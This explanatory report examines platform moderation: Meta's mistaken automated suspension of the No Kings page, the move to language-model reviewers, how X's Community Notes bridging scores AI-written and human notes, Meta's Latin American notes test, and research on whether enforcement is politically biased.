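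Meta said that automation was involved. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the company's explanation changed overnight. On the day, spokesman Andy Stone blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, he wrote that security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts. In a statement quoted in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026), Stone said this looked like bot traffic and caused Meta's "automated protections" to take the account offline by mistake. Meta apologised.

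This was a failure of bot detection, and nobody had accused the coalition of spreading misinformation. Bot detection and misinformation labelling software are designed to detect different things, but both can mistake enthusiastic supporters for a coordinated campaign, because people who post about the same event at the same moment resemble bots in some ways. IANS's *Meta faces scrutiny over political speech* (2026) points out that there is no evidence that Meta targeted the group for its politics. The coalition said the explanation did not "add up" and asked why the #NoKings hashtag had stopped showing posts on Instagram's desktop site for part of the afternoon.

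It is less clear whether any person approved the suspension. Fourteen state attorneys general asked Meta this on 26 October and requested an answer within three days. The Oversight Board said that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error. It also asked why the account was not in cross-check, a programme that guarantees human review before Meta acts against certain important accounts.

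Ten days after the No Kings suspension, Meta suspended an Instagram page for Latino voters run by the campaign of Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida. The election was a week away, and Nixon was holding a rally in a county with a large Puerto Rican community. Carbonaro reports that Instagram gave her until 25 April 2027 to appeal. The page was back by the next morning, but a six-month appeal window is of little use to a candidate so close to an election. If the No Kings suspension had gone through a process as slow as Appeals Centre Europe's, the decision would have come around 21 December, seven weeks after the polls closed.

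Companies can review decisions much faster when they have a strong reason to. During Brazil's presidential election that same month, President Lula da Silva's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting his reach, and the court threatened the company with daily fines. Wallace reports that Meta's reply listed human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. The No Kings Coalition asked for a broader guarantee that a person would review every automated action on content about the midterms within one hour. That could be a huge number of posts, and Meta might only be able to manage it by acting on fewer of them.

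McSherry (2026) writes for EFF in *Social Media When Elections Are Close* that perfect moderation at this scale is impossible, but that powerful platforms still have to get reasonably close. A fairly cheap step would be to put more campaigns and civic groups into cross-check before an election. This would probably have prevented the No Kings suspension. It would not help the woman with the leaked test results, who is not on any list of important accounts, and it would best protect people who can already get an apology from a spokesman. A rule that covers everyone would have to depend on the type of action the platform takes rather than on whose account is affected. For example, a platform could let software send any post to a reviewer but require a person's approval before it restricts political speech.

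### When the reviewer is also a model

Meta is instead moving away from human review. By June 2026, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of its review requests, and the company aimed to automate 90% or more for some kinds of violation by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Wallace. Meta said the models made 13% fewer errors than people and caught 10% more violations. Some employees warned that the change was too fast and had too little oversight.

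If Meta's figures are right, they are a serious argument against having a person make every decision. The models would make about 870 mistakes for every 1,000 made by human reviewers, so requiring human decisions would wrong about 130 more users. But the figures cover Meta's moderation in general, and a model that recognises nudity better than people do may not be better at judging a disputed claim about vaccines.

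But a company that relies on this argument is saying that its software makes better decisions, so it can no longer say the software is only an aid. It needs to support that argument with published error rates, broken down by type of claim, instead of pointing to a human reviewer who may no longer be there.

Replacing people with models is riskier on appeals than on first decisions. Google says that a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision hears each YouTube appeal. This rule is meant to help because a second person may notice something the first one missed. If a model flags the woman's post because it can find no news report about the lead, and the same model reviews her appeal, it will probably search the same sources and find nothing again. A person could open the leaked test results or call the water company.

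## Letting users with opposing views approve AI-written notes

On X, AI note writers can propose Community Notes, but ordinary users see a note only if volunteer raters approve it. X ranks notes by agreement among raters who usually disagree, a method called bridging, so a majority of votes is not enough.

### How bridging scores a note

An early version of the system recommended a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful", a rule that a group voting together could exploit. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the replacement, which X still uses in modified form. The software codes each rating as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". It then searches for the numbers that come closest to reproducing all the ratings with this formula:

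predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The first term, μ, reflects how readily people in general call notes helpful. The rater intercept measures how lenient one person is. The two viewpoint factors place raters and notes on a scale from negative to positive, and the software infers these positions entirely from who has rated what. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* reports that, in practice, negative values correspond to left-leaning rating patterns and positive values to right-leaning ones. If a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their viewpoint factors is positive, so the model predicts a good rating and gives the note little credit for it. The note intercept captures the support that leniency and viewpoint don't explain, and X uses it as the note's score.

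*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes the rules as of November 2026. To appear, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass further checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful ratings. X recalculates the scores every hour and locks a note's status after two weeks. The software also pulls every note's intercept towards zero, which has the same effect as adding about nine neutral ratings. Since late 2025, a second model has been able to approve some notes with fewer ratings, after the main model has evaluated them.

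In a simplified example, left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1, right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1, and μ plus the rater intercept equals 0.2 for every rater.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 88 of 90 | 12 of 15 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 1 of 10 | 12 of 15 |
| All raters who found it helpful | 89 of 100 | 24 of 30 |
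| Viewpoint factor | −0.47 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Result | Hidden | Shown |

Note A has more helpful votes and a higher share of them, but it scores lower than Note B and does not appear. Its average rating is 0.98 on the left, 0.78 above the expected 0.2, and 0.10 on the right, 0.10 below. The viewpoint factor can account for the gap between the two sides, so the intercept ends up near the midpoint of these differences, (0.78 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.34. The pull towards zero lowers it to 0.29. Note B is rated 0.6 above expectation on both sides, which the pull reduces to 0.6 × 30 ÷ (30 + 9) = 0.46. Ten more helpful votes from the left would leave Note A at 0.29. If four of the nine right-leaning raters who disliked it changed their minds, it would rise to 0.44 and appear.

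A note also needs enough ratings. If only ten people had rated Note B, with the same 80% approval on each side, its intercept would be 0.32 and X would not show it. At that level of approval, it would need 18 ratings. Even a note that everybody found helpful would need nine in this example. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at X, give a similar practical minimum of ten.

### Why most notes never appear

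Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, examined 1.6 million notes from the programme's first four years. Only 8.3% reached "Helpful" status, while 87.7% remained undecided, labelled "Needs More Ratings". Of the posts with a proposed note, 13.55% displayed one at some point.

Some of these notes have no verdict because too few people have rated them. In June 2026, 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes that had met every condition except the 0.40 cut-off, and estimated that about a third would clear it if they got more ratings like the ones they already had. But 44% of the older notes in that group received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

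Other notes have enough ratings, but only from one side. The R Street Institute found that 22,499 of the notes AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026 had no verdict, and that only 7,040 of these had too few ratings. A filter for one-sided support had blocked the other 15,500 or so, roughly half of all the notes the AI accounts wrote.

Notes that are approved often arrive late. Mohammadi and colleagues report an average delay of 26 hours. The R Street Institute reports a median of about six hours between when a note is written and its first verdict. The median is much shorter because a minority of very slow notes raises the average.

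Researchers have proposed ways to speed this up. The current model adjusts for raters' viewpoints but otherwise gives all raters equal influence. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes giving more influence to raters whose votes track the quality of notes. In tests on widely seen notes, this method needed 26 to 40% fewer ratings for the same accuracy. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its support is at least as strong and as broad as that for several notes X has already shown. Applied to 857,256 past notes, this rule would have published 35,945 that X did not.

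A lower threshold would also make it easier to attach a bad note to a true post. Requiring more ratings protects posters against small organised groups, though this protection is already imperfect. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, tested the algorithm on simulated raters and found that it suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes. Laprevotte reports that in those simulations, a coordinated 5 to 20% of raters could keep chosen notes from appearing, and cites other work in which accounts faked agreement across the political divide. One side's disapproval is enough to block a note, but forcing one through takes accounts that the software classes as being on both sides, so it is probably easier to abuse the system to keep notes off false posts than to attach bad notes to true ones.

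### How an AI writer earns its place

Anyone with a verified X account who is not already a contributor can apply to run an AI writer. Miller and colleagues describe an entrance test based on the writer's 50 most recent practice notes. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of harassment and abuse. A model called ClaimOpinion scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the practice notes must score higher than the lowest-scoring fifth of notes that raters previously approved, and no more than 30% may score as low as the lowest-scoring twentieth.

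None of these tests checks whether a note is true, so only the raters judge its accuracy. Of 65 accounts that began the test, 32 later published notes for rating and 19 were still active in June 2026.

After that, a writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that raters approved minus the number they rejected, as a share of all the notes it wrote over a recent period. The calculation mostly excludes notes that too few people rated. If raters approve 18 of a writer's last 100 notes and reject three, its hit rate is 15%, and it may write up to 200 notes a day. A rate of 10% allows 50, and 20% or more allows the maximum of 500. If raters reject eight of the last ten notes they reached a verdict on, the quota drops to two.

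X holds its AI writers to a much stricter standard than its human writers. By the measure it applies to AI writers, human writers have a hit rate of 1.4%, which is the share of their notes approved (10.4%) minus the share rejected (9.0%). An AI writer with that record could publish about five notes a day.

X also limits AI writers to feeds of posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether something is true. In June 2026, the smallest feed held about 430 posts a day, each with several explicit requests. The largest held about 24,000 a day, and a single question to Grok could be enough to include a post. Only writers with at least 100 more approvals than rejections over 90 days may use the largest feed.

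### One writer with half the notes

The Community Writer, an AI writer, wrote 41% of all the notes proposed on X in June 2026 and 52% of the notes X showed that month. Miller and colleagues, who operate it, say it runs outside X's internal systems and faces the same tests and quotas as every other writer. They have released its code.

The writer first uses a model to predict which posts will probably get an approved note, and skips most of the others. Two versions of Grok, one of them trained on what raters have found helpful before, research the remaining posts and draft notes. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, or whose sources don't match the picture or video in the post. After publication, the writer checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three or four ratings.

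Over four weeks, the largest feed supplied 682,889 posts. The prediction model kept 116,649 of them, the writer submitted notes on 8,981, and raters approved notes on 946. Human raters do decide which notes appear, as X says, but software first filters out about 99 in 100 of that feed's posts, so raters never get a note from this writer on them.

Miller and colleagues argue that AI adds to human work instead of replacing it. Among posts with an approved note, 42% had only AI-written notes and 30% had only human-written ones. They take the 42% to mean that people saw the AI's note, found it good enough and did not write another. Some people may also never have seen the post, or may have stopped writing because an AI note usually appears first. The R Street Institute's figures support the team's view up to March 2026, since people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while the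 AI accounts' monthly output grew from 93 to about 8,000. By September, X was showing 86% more notes a day than it had a year earlier.

### Do raters prefer notes written by AI?

Outside researchers have reached apparently conflicting findings on whether AI notes are more likely to appear than human notes. The R Street Institute counted 423,915 notes, 31,464 of them by 24 AI accounts, and found that AI notes were twice as likely to appear. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap in the same direction. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, a field trial, found that AI notes were less likely to appear. Two MIT researchers built their own AI writer for the trial and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

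| Study | Notes compared | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| De and colleagues | All notes, February to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* | Notes on 1,597 posts, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The choice of posts explains much of the difference. People's success rate doubles, from about 9% to 18%, in the one study limited to posts that users had flagged and an AI writer had judged worth correcting. Elsewhere, people write notes about anything, including obscure posts that hardly anyone will rate, so the first two studies compare AI notes on promising posts with human notes on all kinds of posts. X's quotas also restrict AI writers with poor records, while a human contributor's weak notes all count towards the average.

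Timing explains why the AI did worse in the field trial. An AI writer has to wait until users have flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and the formula gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. To correct for this, the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher on average than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18). A few more of them also passed the cut-off, but that difference was too small to rule out chance.

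The AI's advantage is clearer in the trial's 108,169 individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored its notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, but right-leaning raters only about 0.01 higher. The AI cited Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking site Snopes far more often than human writers did, which may have impressed some raters more than others.

The R Street Institute also reports a success rate of 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human ones. These rates exclude notes without a verdict, including those that the filter for one-sided support had blocked. They show that when raters reach a verdict on an AI note, they rarely reject it, but they are a poor measure of a note's chance of reaching readers.

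Notes that people and software write together have done much worse. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. De and colleagues examined all 19,146 versions of these notes up to May and found that only 1.8% had reached "Helpful" status. Counting each version separately lowers the rate, but even if every approved version had been on a different post, only about 3% of the 10,600 posts would have received an approved note.

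The suggestions seem to help, since the final versions scored better than the first drafts. About 5% of the suggestions objected to using AI for notes at all. But joint notes attracted too few raters. The median joint note had five, compared with 12 for an AI note and 23 for a human one, and only about 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. More than three-quarters of the posts with a joint note had no other note, so fewer people may have seen or cared about those posts.

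### Who chooses what gets checked

Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and described the people behind the bots as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. The concentration may be greater than the number of accounts suggests, because the Community Writer uses several accounts. In the following month, it alone produced more than half of the visible notes.

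Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers", citing their growing number. Miller and colleagues add that users' requests fill the feeds, that anyone can enter a competing writer, and that no AI writer can make X show a note. These conditions limit an operator who wants to attack one party. Raters from that party would presumably mark down the operator's notes, which would shrink its quota.

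Raters do much less to limit an operator who leaves things out. Like reviewers who see only the posts that software sends them, they cannot correct for falsehoods that a dominant AI writer skips, even if most of those come from one party. Other contributors can fill the gap, but only if they notice it. Indicator reports that the languages and topics AI contributors cover already reflect how their software is set up.

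According to the R Street Institute, X's system also lets AI writers propose a note only on a post they classify as misleading, whereas people classify the post as not misleading in almost 18% of their notes. People often begin notes arguing that a post needs no correction with "NNN", for "note not needed". Because AI writers can't submit notes defending a post, a larger share of the notes that raters see will argue for a correction as AI's share of proposals grows.

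### Writing for approval

Tying an AI writer's quota to its ratings creates a strong incentive to write notes that raters like. Some of the results are good. Compared with human-written notes in the field trial, the AI's notes were less likely to be rated argumentative or speculative and more likely to be praised for their sources. The R Street Institute found much the same across all AI writers.

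Raters in neither study, however, thought AI notes were more accurate. Among people who marked a note as unhelpful, 31.9% called the AI's notes incorrect and 31.6% called human notes incorrect, according to the R Street Institute. The field trial found no significant difference either. The AI's advantage seems to come from its tone and sources. None of these studies independently checked whether the notes were true, and volunteers may find it harder to spot an error in a calm, well-sourced note.

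Some evidence about the notes that X shows is reassuring. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, in which 97% were entirely accurate. But that study appeared in 2024, before AI writers existed, and covered a subject with plentiful official sources.

Raters' most common complaint about AI notes is that they are unnecessary. They gave this reason in 50.6% of their unhelpful ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. In a typical case, a note correctly identified the origin of a meme character, but the post was a joke. Bridging works well for the person who made the joke, because people on both sides can see that it needs no correction. But the R Street Institute estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours in seven months on AI notes they considered unnecessary.

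### Subjects on which the sides never agree

In August 2023, Donald Trump posted his police mugshot with a caption that began "Election Interference". Contributors proposed 90 notes on it, the most for any post in Mohammadi and colleagues' data, and X showed none of them. The same review cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never appeared. *Request a Note* (2025) found that even among posts where users had asked for a note, those about politics or science were less likely to get one.

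Critics call this a partisan veto because a falsehood stays unlabelled if one side refuses to accept an accurate correction, however many people vote for the note. The AI writers' design could make this worse, because a writer that skips posts unlikely to get an approved note will learn to avoid the most divisive subjects. In the largest feed, the Community Writer's prediction model discarded about a quarter of the posts that did get an approved note from a person.

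So far, AI notes on divisive subjects seem to appear more often than human ones. The R Street Institute found that 15.8% of AI notes about politics appeared, compared with 5.7% of human ones. For war and conflict, the figures were 13.2% and 7.1%. Neutral wording probably helps, but the AI writers may also have picked the easier political posts. Notes were rare on every subject, contested or not, in Wack and Warren's sample of posts that users had asked Grok about. The share displaying a note ranged from 1.9% for sport to 5.1% for technology.

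The veto is also the system's main attraction from a free-speech point of view, because neither side can attach a correction to the other's posts unless some users on the other side agree. This should keep unfair labels rare but leave many falsehoods unlabelled, much as setting a classifier's threshold very high would.

Requiring approval from users with opposing views can protect false posts as well as true ones. In the case of the woman who posted about lead in her town's water, an AI writer might find only the company's denial and propose a note citing it. X would probably not show the note, because few raters would ever see such a local post. But if the company posted a false denial, a note linking to the leaked results would probably fail for the same reason. On a national controversy, the requirement doesn't protect a true claim that is unpopular with both parties, since both sides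 might approve a note against it.

Bridging also protects only groups that differ along the single dimension it models. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that the number of dimensions in the model affects which notes appear and which communities go without them. In a country divided by language or religion as well as by party, a note could win approval from left and right while nearly everyone in a small minority rejected it. The software would count this as agreement, although the minority would feel outvoted.

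### Meta's notes and the falsehoods they miss

Meta describes its system much as X describes its own. According to *Facebook Community Notes*, a note appears when contributors who normally disagree find it helpful, and contributors, not Meta, make that decision. By September 2026, Meta had 1.4 million US contributors, who had produced more than 50,000 published notes in a year and a half.

Most of the falsehoods that professional fact-checkers find don't get these notes. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the French news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. The equivalent figure for X was 20.5%. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

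Meta replied that on a given day it labels twice as many posts with notes as it did under its American fact-checking programme, and that its system is newer than X's and needs time. Both sides can be right, because users and fact-checkers choose different posts. A test based on one fact-checker's choices tends to make any other system look bad. But vaccines and voter fraud are important subjects. Angie Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told Mantzarlis that the claims that matter most, "especially the polarizing ones, go unnoted".

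Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compares the 50,000 notes with the 49 million pieces of content that carried a fact-checking label in the European Union in 2025. The EU is a larger market, and its figure includes every labelled copy of the same content, so the gap is weak evidence of how many separate claims each system checked. The gap does show how much Meta's matching software adds to fact-checkers' reach. Notes have no equivalent software, so each new upload of a hoax needs its own note and ratings. Notes are therefore slow to contain a hoax, but a mistaken note also cannot spread to thousands of other people's posts.

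Both companies could reduce the gap by applying approved notes to exact copies of a post and holding a new vote if a poster objects. This would bring some of the risk of repeated mistakes that comes with matching.

### The test in Latin America

The 16 countries in Meta's September 2026 test include Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Nicaragua and Venezuela. Users there can sign up as contributors, but Meta will not publish any notes during the test, and its fact-checking partners will continue to work. The company says it will evaluate the results country by country.

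The Oversight Board (2026) welcomed the caution but wants Meta to base any launch on an analysis of each country's risks, and to publish data on how the American programme has performed before expanding it. The Board had warned earlier in the year that notes could do harm under repressive governments, during political violence or where large disinformation networks operate, and said in September that such conditions "certainly exist" in some of the 16 countries. An organised network could use its votes to block accurate notes about a government, and people who fear that government may not sign up to outvote the network.

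The Board also urged Meta not to treat notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. Meta had mentioned phasing out fact-checking in its announcement, although it had told the Board that the two programmes serve different purposes. Evidence from X supports the Board's position. About one note in twenty cites a fact-checking organisation, according to research that Mohammadi and colleagues review, and the share is higher on sensitive topics. AI writers may depend on fact-checkers even more. In the field trial, 3.9% of AI-written notes cited Snopes, compared with 0.7% of notes written by people. If Meta stops paying fact-checkers in a country where few others do this work, both volunteers and AI writers will have less to cite.

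Keeping both systems would cost more and would not satisfy people who consider the fact-checkers biased, but it would let Meta compare the two on the same posts in the same country before choosing between them. Mündges points out that Meta has not said how quickly notes would have to appear, how many viral falsehoods they would have to cover, or what result would persuade it to keep professional fact-checkers in any of the 16 countries.

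## Testing whether enforcement is politically biased

A fair platform would penalise one political side more than the other if that side posted more misinformation. Unequal penalties are common, and people on the more penalised side tend to see them as proof of bias, but they don't prove it on their own. A list of penalties is even weaker evidence if its author chose the cases. According to Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*, the commentator Richard Hanania tried to show that Twitter was biased by collecting 22 suspended accounts. Trump supporters held 21 of them, and the list included the American Nazi Party's account.

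To test for political bias, an auditor has to know how often each side breaks the rules. The auditor can't get this from the platform's records, because those records would reflect any bias in its moderators' decisions.

### Suspensions after the 2020 election

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to measure behaviour independently, which appeared in *Nature* in October 2024. The researchers randomly sampled 9,000 users from 100,000 who had shared hashtags about the US election on Twitter in October 2020. Half the sample had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a 4.4-fold difference.

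The researchers then looked at the news links each user had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, the 20 with the highest volume in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news). Because critics suspect fact-checkers of leaning left, a politically balanced panel of 970 Americans rated the sites too. By the panel's ratings, the median Trump supporter had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden supporter. Trump supporters also shared more low-quality links when the researchers used only the Republican panellists' ratings.

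According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, the panel gave fairly high ratings to two conservative outlets, the New York Post and the Daily Mail, and its lowest to obscure sites such as Before It's News.

The researchers also simulated suspending users without regard to their politics. In one version, each link to a low-quality site carries a 1% chance of suspension, so a user who shares *n* such links has a 1 − 0.99^*n* chance of being suspended, or about 10% for 10 links and 33% for 40. Applied to the links that the 9,000 users had shared, this rule would suspend 2.41 times as many Trump supporters as Biden supporters. Results were equivalent with the fact-checkers' ratings.

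A ratio of 2.41 is well below 4.4. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 1% was only an example and Twitter suspended people for many reasons besides misinformation. Still, something else probably contributed to the real gap. The researchers estimated that the Trump accounts were more likely to be bots. *How does Twitter account moderation work?* cites a study that found accounts suspended around the same election used more curses and derogatory words. Twitter also removed 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory after the Capitol riot of January 2021, which fell within the nine months.

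Political bias could also have contributed to the suspensions, and Mosleh says the analyses do not rule it out. According to a chart in the study, reproduced in Tech Policy Press' *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation News Consumption and Content Moderation*, political orientation was "not a unique predictor" of suspension, meaning that knowing a user's politics added little once the researchers knew how the user behaved. But politics and low-quality links were so closely correlated in this sample that statistics alone can't easily show which moderators were reacting to.

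The study found the same association between conservatism and sharing low-quality content in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, including a survey experiment in 16 countries in which conservatives were more willing to share clearly false claims about COVID-19. The sharing gap is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to Twitter in 2020. But these datasets don't cover what platforms did about the sharing, so the evidence on enforcement still comes from one platform in one country. Rand, one of the researchers, cautions that people who post about politics are not typical of the public. Reason magazine adds that Trump's supporters had an obvious motive to share false claims about an election he had just lost, and that Democrats were probably more likely to share dubious explanations after their loss in 2016.

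The study refutes the argument that unequal suspensions prove bias, but it doesn't show whether Twitter treated a Trump supporter and a Biden supporter alike when they did the same thing. Some commentary claims more than the evidence supports. Techdirt, for example, writes that the determining factor in the suspensions was sharing nonsense, although nobody outside Twitter knows why it suspended each account.

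### What Community Notes add

Links to news sites are a crude measure of misinformation, because most posts contain no link and a bad site can publish a true story. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, instead used Community Notes, in which X's users judge individual posts. They collected 218,382 English-language notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred each poster's party using two methods based on whom the person followed. When those methods disagreed or one was unavailable, they applied a language model to the person's posts.

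| | Republican posters | Democratic posters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed notes | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Proposed notes that raters approved | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Approved notes | 13,658 | 5,911 |

Republicans' posts therefore received 2.3 times as many approved notes. When the researchers used only one of the two follow-based methods, the ratio was 1.7 or 2.1, depending on the method. Republicans' share was highest for posts about health, at 82%, and lowest for posts about the economy, at 64%.

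Democrats wrote more than Republicans in a random sample of 474,394 English posts, so posting volume does not appear to explain why Republicans receive more notes. Renault and colleagues also argue against the explanation that Democrats dominate Community Notes and target their opponents. Bridging requires some Republicans to agree before a note appears, so it should have made the partisan gap smaller among approved notes than among proposed ones. The gap was larger, at 2.3 to one among approved notes and 1.5 to one among proposed ones.

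This is strong evidence that fact-checkers did not invent the difference. It also implies that Meta will not end the imbalance by replacing fact-checkers with notes. The researchers also say that bias among raters cannot explain the result, but that claim is less certain.

A note can only appear if enough people see the post and rate the note. The random sample counted posts, not views. In Jackson's *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (2025), the psychologist Sander van der Linden says that right-wing accounts have received more amplification on Twitter. If false Republican posts reach more people than false Democratic ones, they will probably attract more notes and more ratings. The researchers did not adjust the 2.3 figure for the poster's follower count. They did adjust for it when they compared approval rates, and the odds of approval were still 63% higher for notes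 on Republicans' posts.

Bridging is also even-handed only if both sides are equally willing to accept a fair correction of their own side. Suppose each party publishes 100 false posts and every one gets an accurate note. If Republican raters accept 20% of the notes on their own side's posts and Democratic raters accept only 10%, X will show 20 notes on Republican posts and 10 on Democratic ones. The bias could also run the other way. The computer scientist Przemyslaw Grabowicz told Jackson that notes could favour right-wing views if right-wing users take part more, but he had not tested this.

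Bias may also enter when contributors choose which posts to write notes on. *Request a Note* looked at 98,685 posts for which at least five users had requested a note, and found that contributors were more likely to write notes on those by Republicans. They may have recognised that these posts were more misleading, or they may have preferred Republican targets.

### Why unequal behaviour does not prove equal treatment

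Critics can object to how researchers decide what counts as misinformation. In their reply to Jackson, Joshua Tucker and Zeve Sanderson of New York University point out that if the people who classify misinformation are biased, a platform that follows their classifications will look fair. Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute cites a survey in which 90% of misinformation experts leaned left.

The Republican panellists' ratings address much of this concern, but they covered only the 60 sites the researchers gave them. If the list of fake news sites included most of the popular right-wing ones but missed some popular left-wing ones, conservatives would appear to share more low-quality news no matter who rated the sites. People may also distrust a site because they have never heard of it. Community Notes avoid both problems, but who chooses the posts is another problem.

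Even perfect ratings would leave a gap in the argument. Suppose Orange supporters publish 400 false posts and Purple supporters publish 100.

| How the platform treats false posts | Orange posts labelled | Purple posts labelled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels half of each side's | 200 | 50 | 4 to 1 |
| Labels 60% of Orange's and 40% of Purple's | 240 | 40 | 6 to 1 |
| Labels 30% of Orange's and 60% of Purple's | 120 | 60 | 2 to 1 |

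Orange gets more labels in every row, including the last, where the platform is more lenient toward Orange. The last row could describe real platforms, since Techdirt maintains that Twitter and Facebook relaxed their rules for Trump supporters to avoid accusations of bias. To tell which row applies, an auditor who had proved that Orange posts four times as many falsehoods would still need to find the share of each side's false posts that the platform labelled.

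### Comparing like with like

In a matched-case test, an auditor compares pairs of posts, one from each political side, that make the same claim in nearly the same words, at about the same time and with similar reach. An even-handed platform should make the same decision on both posts or, when its decisions differ, favour each side equally often.

Suppose an auditor finds 1,000 pairs of comparable false posts, each with one Orange post and one Purple post. The platform labelled both posts in 200 pairs, neither in 600, only the Orange post in 130, and only the Purple post in 70. An even-handed platform would produce a split as uneven as 130 to 70 in far fewer than one in a thousand audits. The auditor should repeat the test with true posts, because wrongly labelling one side's true posts is a different fault from missing the other side's false ones.

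No published study seems to have done this for misinformation labels, but several come close. Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019), in *Bias Misperceived*, checked which of 84,068 comments on 258 political YouTube videos disappeared between January and June 2018. Comments under right-leaning videos disappeared more often. The researchers then matched comments by propensity score, an estimate of how likely a comment is to come from a right-leaning video given its other features. These features included swearing, the video's popularity, how extreme its channel was and whether fact-checkers had found the video false. After matching, no significant difference between left and right remained.

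However, the test classified comments by the video's politics, not the commenter's, so a liberal heckling a conservative counted as right-leaning. Comments were also more likely to be removed for swearing or hate speech than for falsehood. Jiang and colleagues could not tell whether YouTube, the video's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. Their follow-up, *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation* (2020), reports that the result held in moderate simulations, including those with slight bias among the fact-checkers, but not in extreme ones, where bias appeared against both left and right.

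In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) compared Facebook news pages with the same reputation but different politics. They studied posts from 2,551 American pages between 14 December 2020 and 15 January 2021, and found that 10,811 posts had later disappeared. The table gives the removed posts' share of all likes, comments and other engagement in each category.

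| Kind of page | Far left | Slightly left | Centre | Slightly right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known for misinformation | 1.02% | 2.67% | 3.34% | 6.97% | 1.19% |
| Other | 0.57% | 0.19% | 0.29% | 0.07% | 0.53% |

Among pages known for misinformation, slightly right-leaning pages lost far more than slightly left-leaning ones, but far-right pages lost about as much as far-left ones. Among the other pages, slightly right-leaning ones lost the least. Goldstein and colleagues have no explanation for the pattern at the extremes. A few viral posts can change these figures a lot, and two pages with the same reputation may post very different things.

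Timing explains some of the imbalance. The researchers saw no major partisan bias in removals before 4 January. In the following week, which included the Capitol riot, far-right pages accounted for 50.8% of the engagement on removed posts and slightly right pages for another 21.9%. Facebook had just banned praise for the riot, and on 11 January it said it would remove content containing "Stop the Steal", the slogan of people who claimed Trump had won.

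Studies have found that platforms often treat nearly identical posts inconsistently. *LAMBRETTA* (2022) found 17,241 pairs of near-identical tweets about fraud in the 2020 election in which Twitter had put a warning on at least one tweet. Twitter had labelled both tweets in only 3,857 of those pairs, or 22%. *How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising* (2022) found 11,549 copies of political advertisements that platforms had left up after removing an identical copy. With this much inconsistency, anyone can find a pair of posts that seems to prove bias in either direction. Neither finding shows whether the errors affected one party more than the other.

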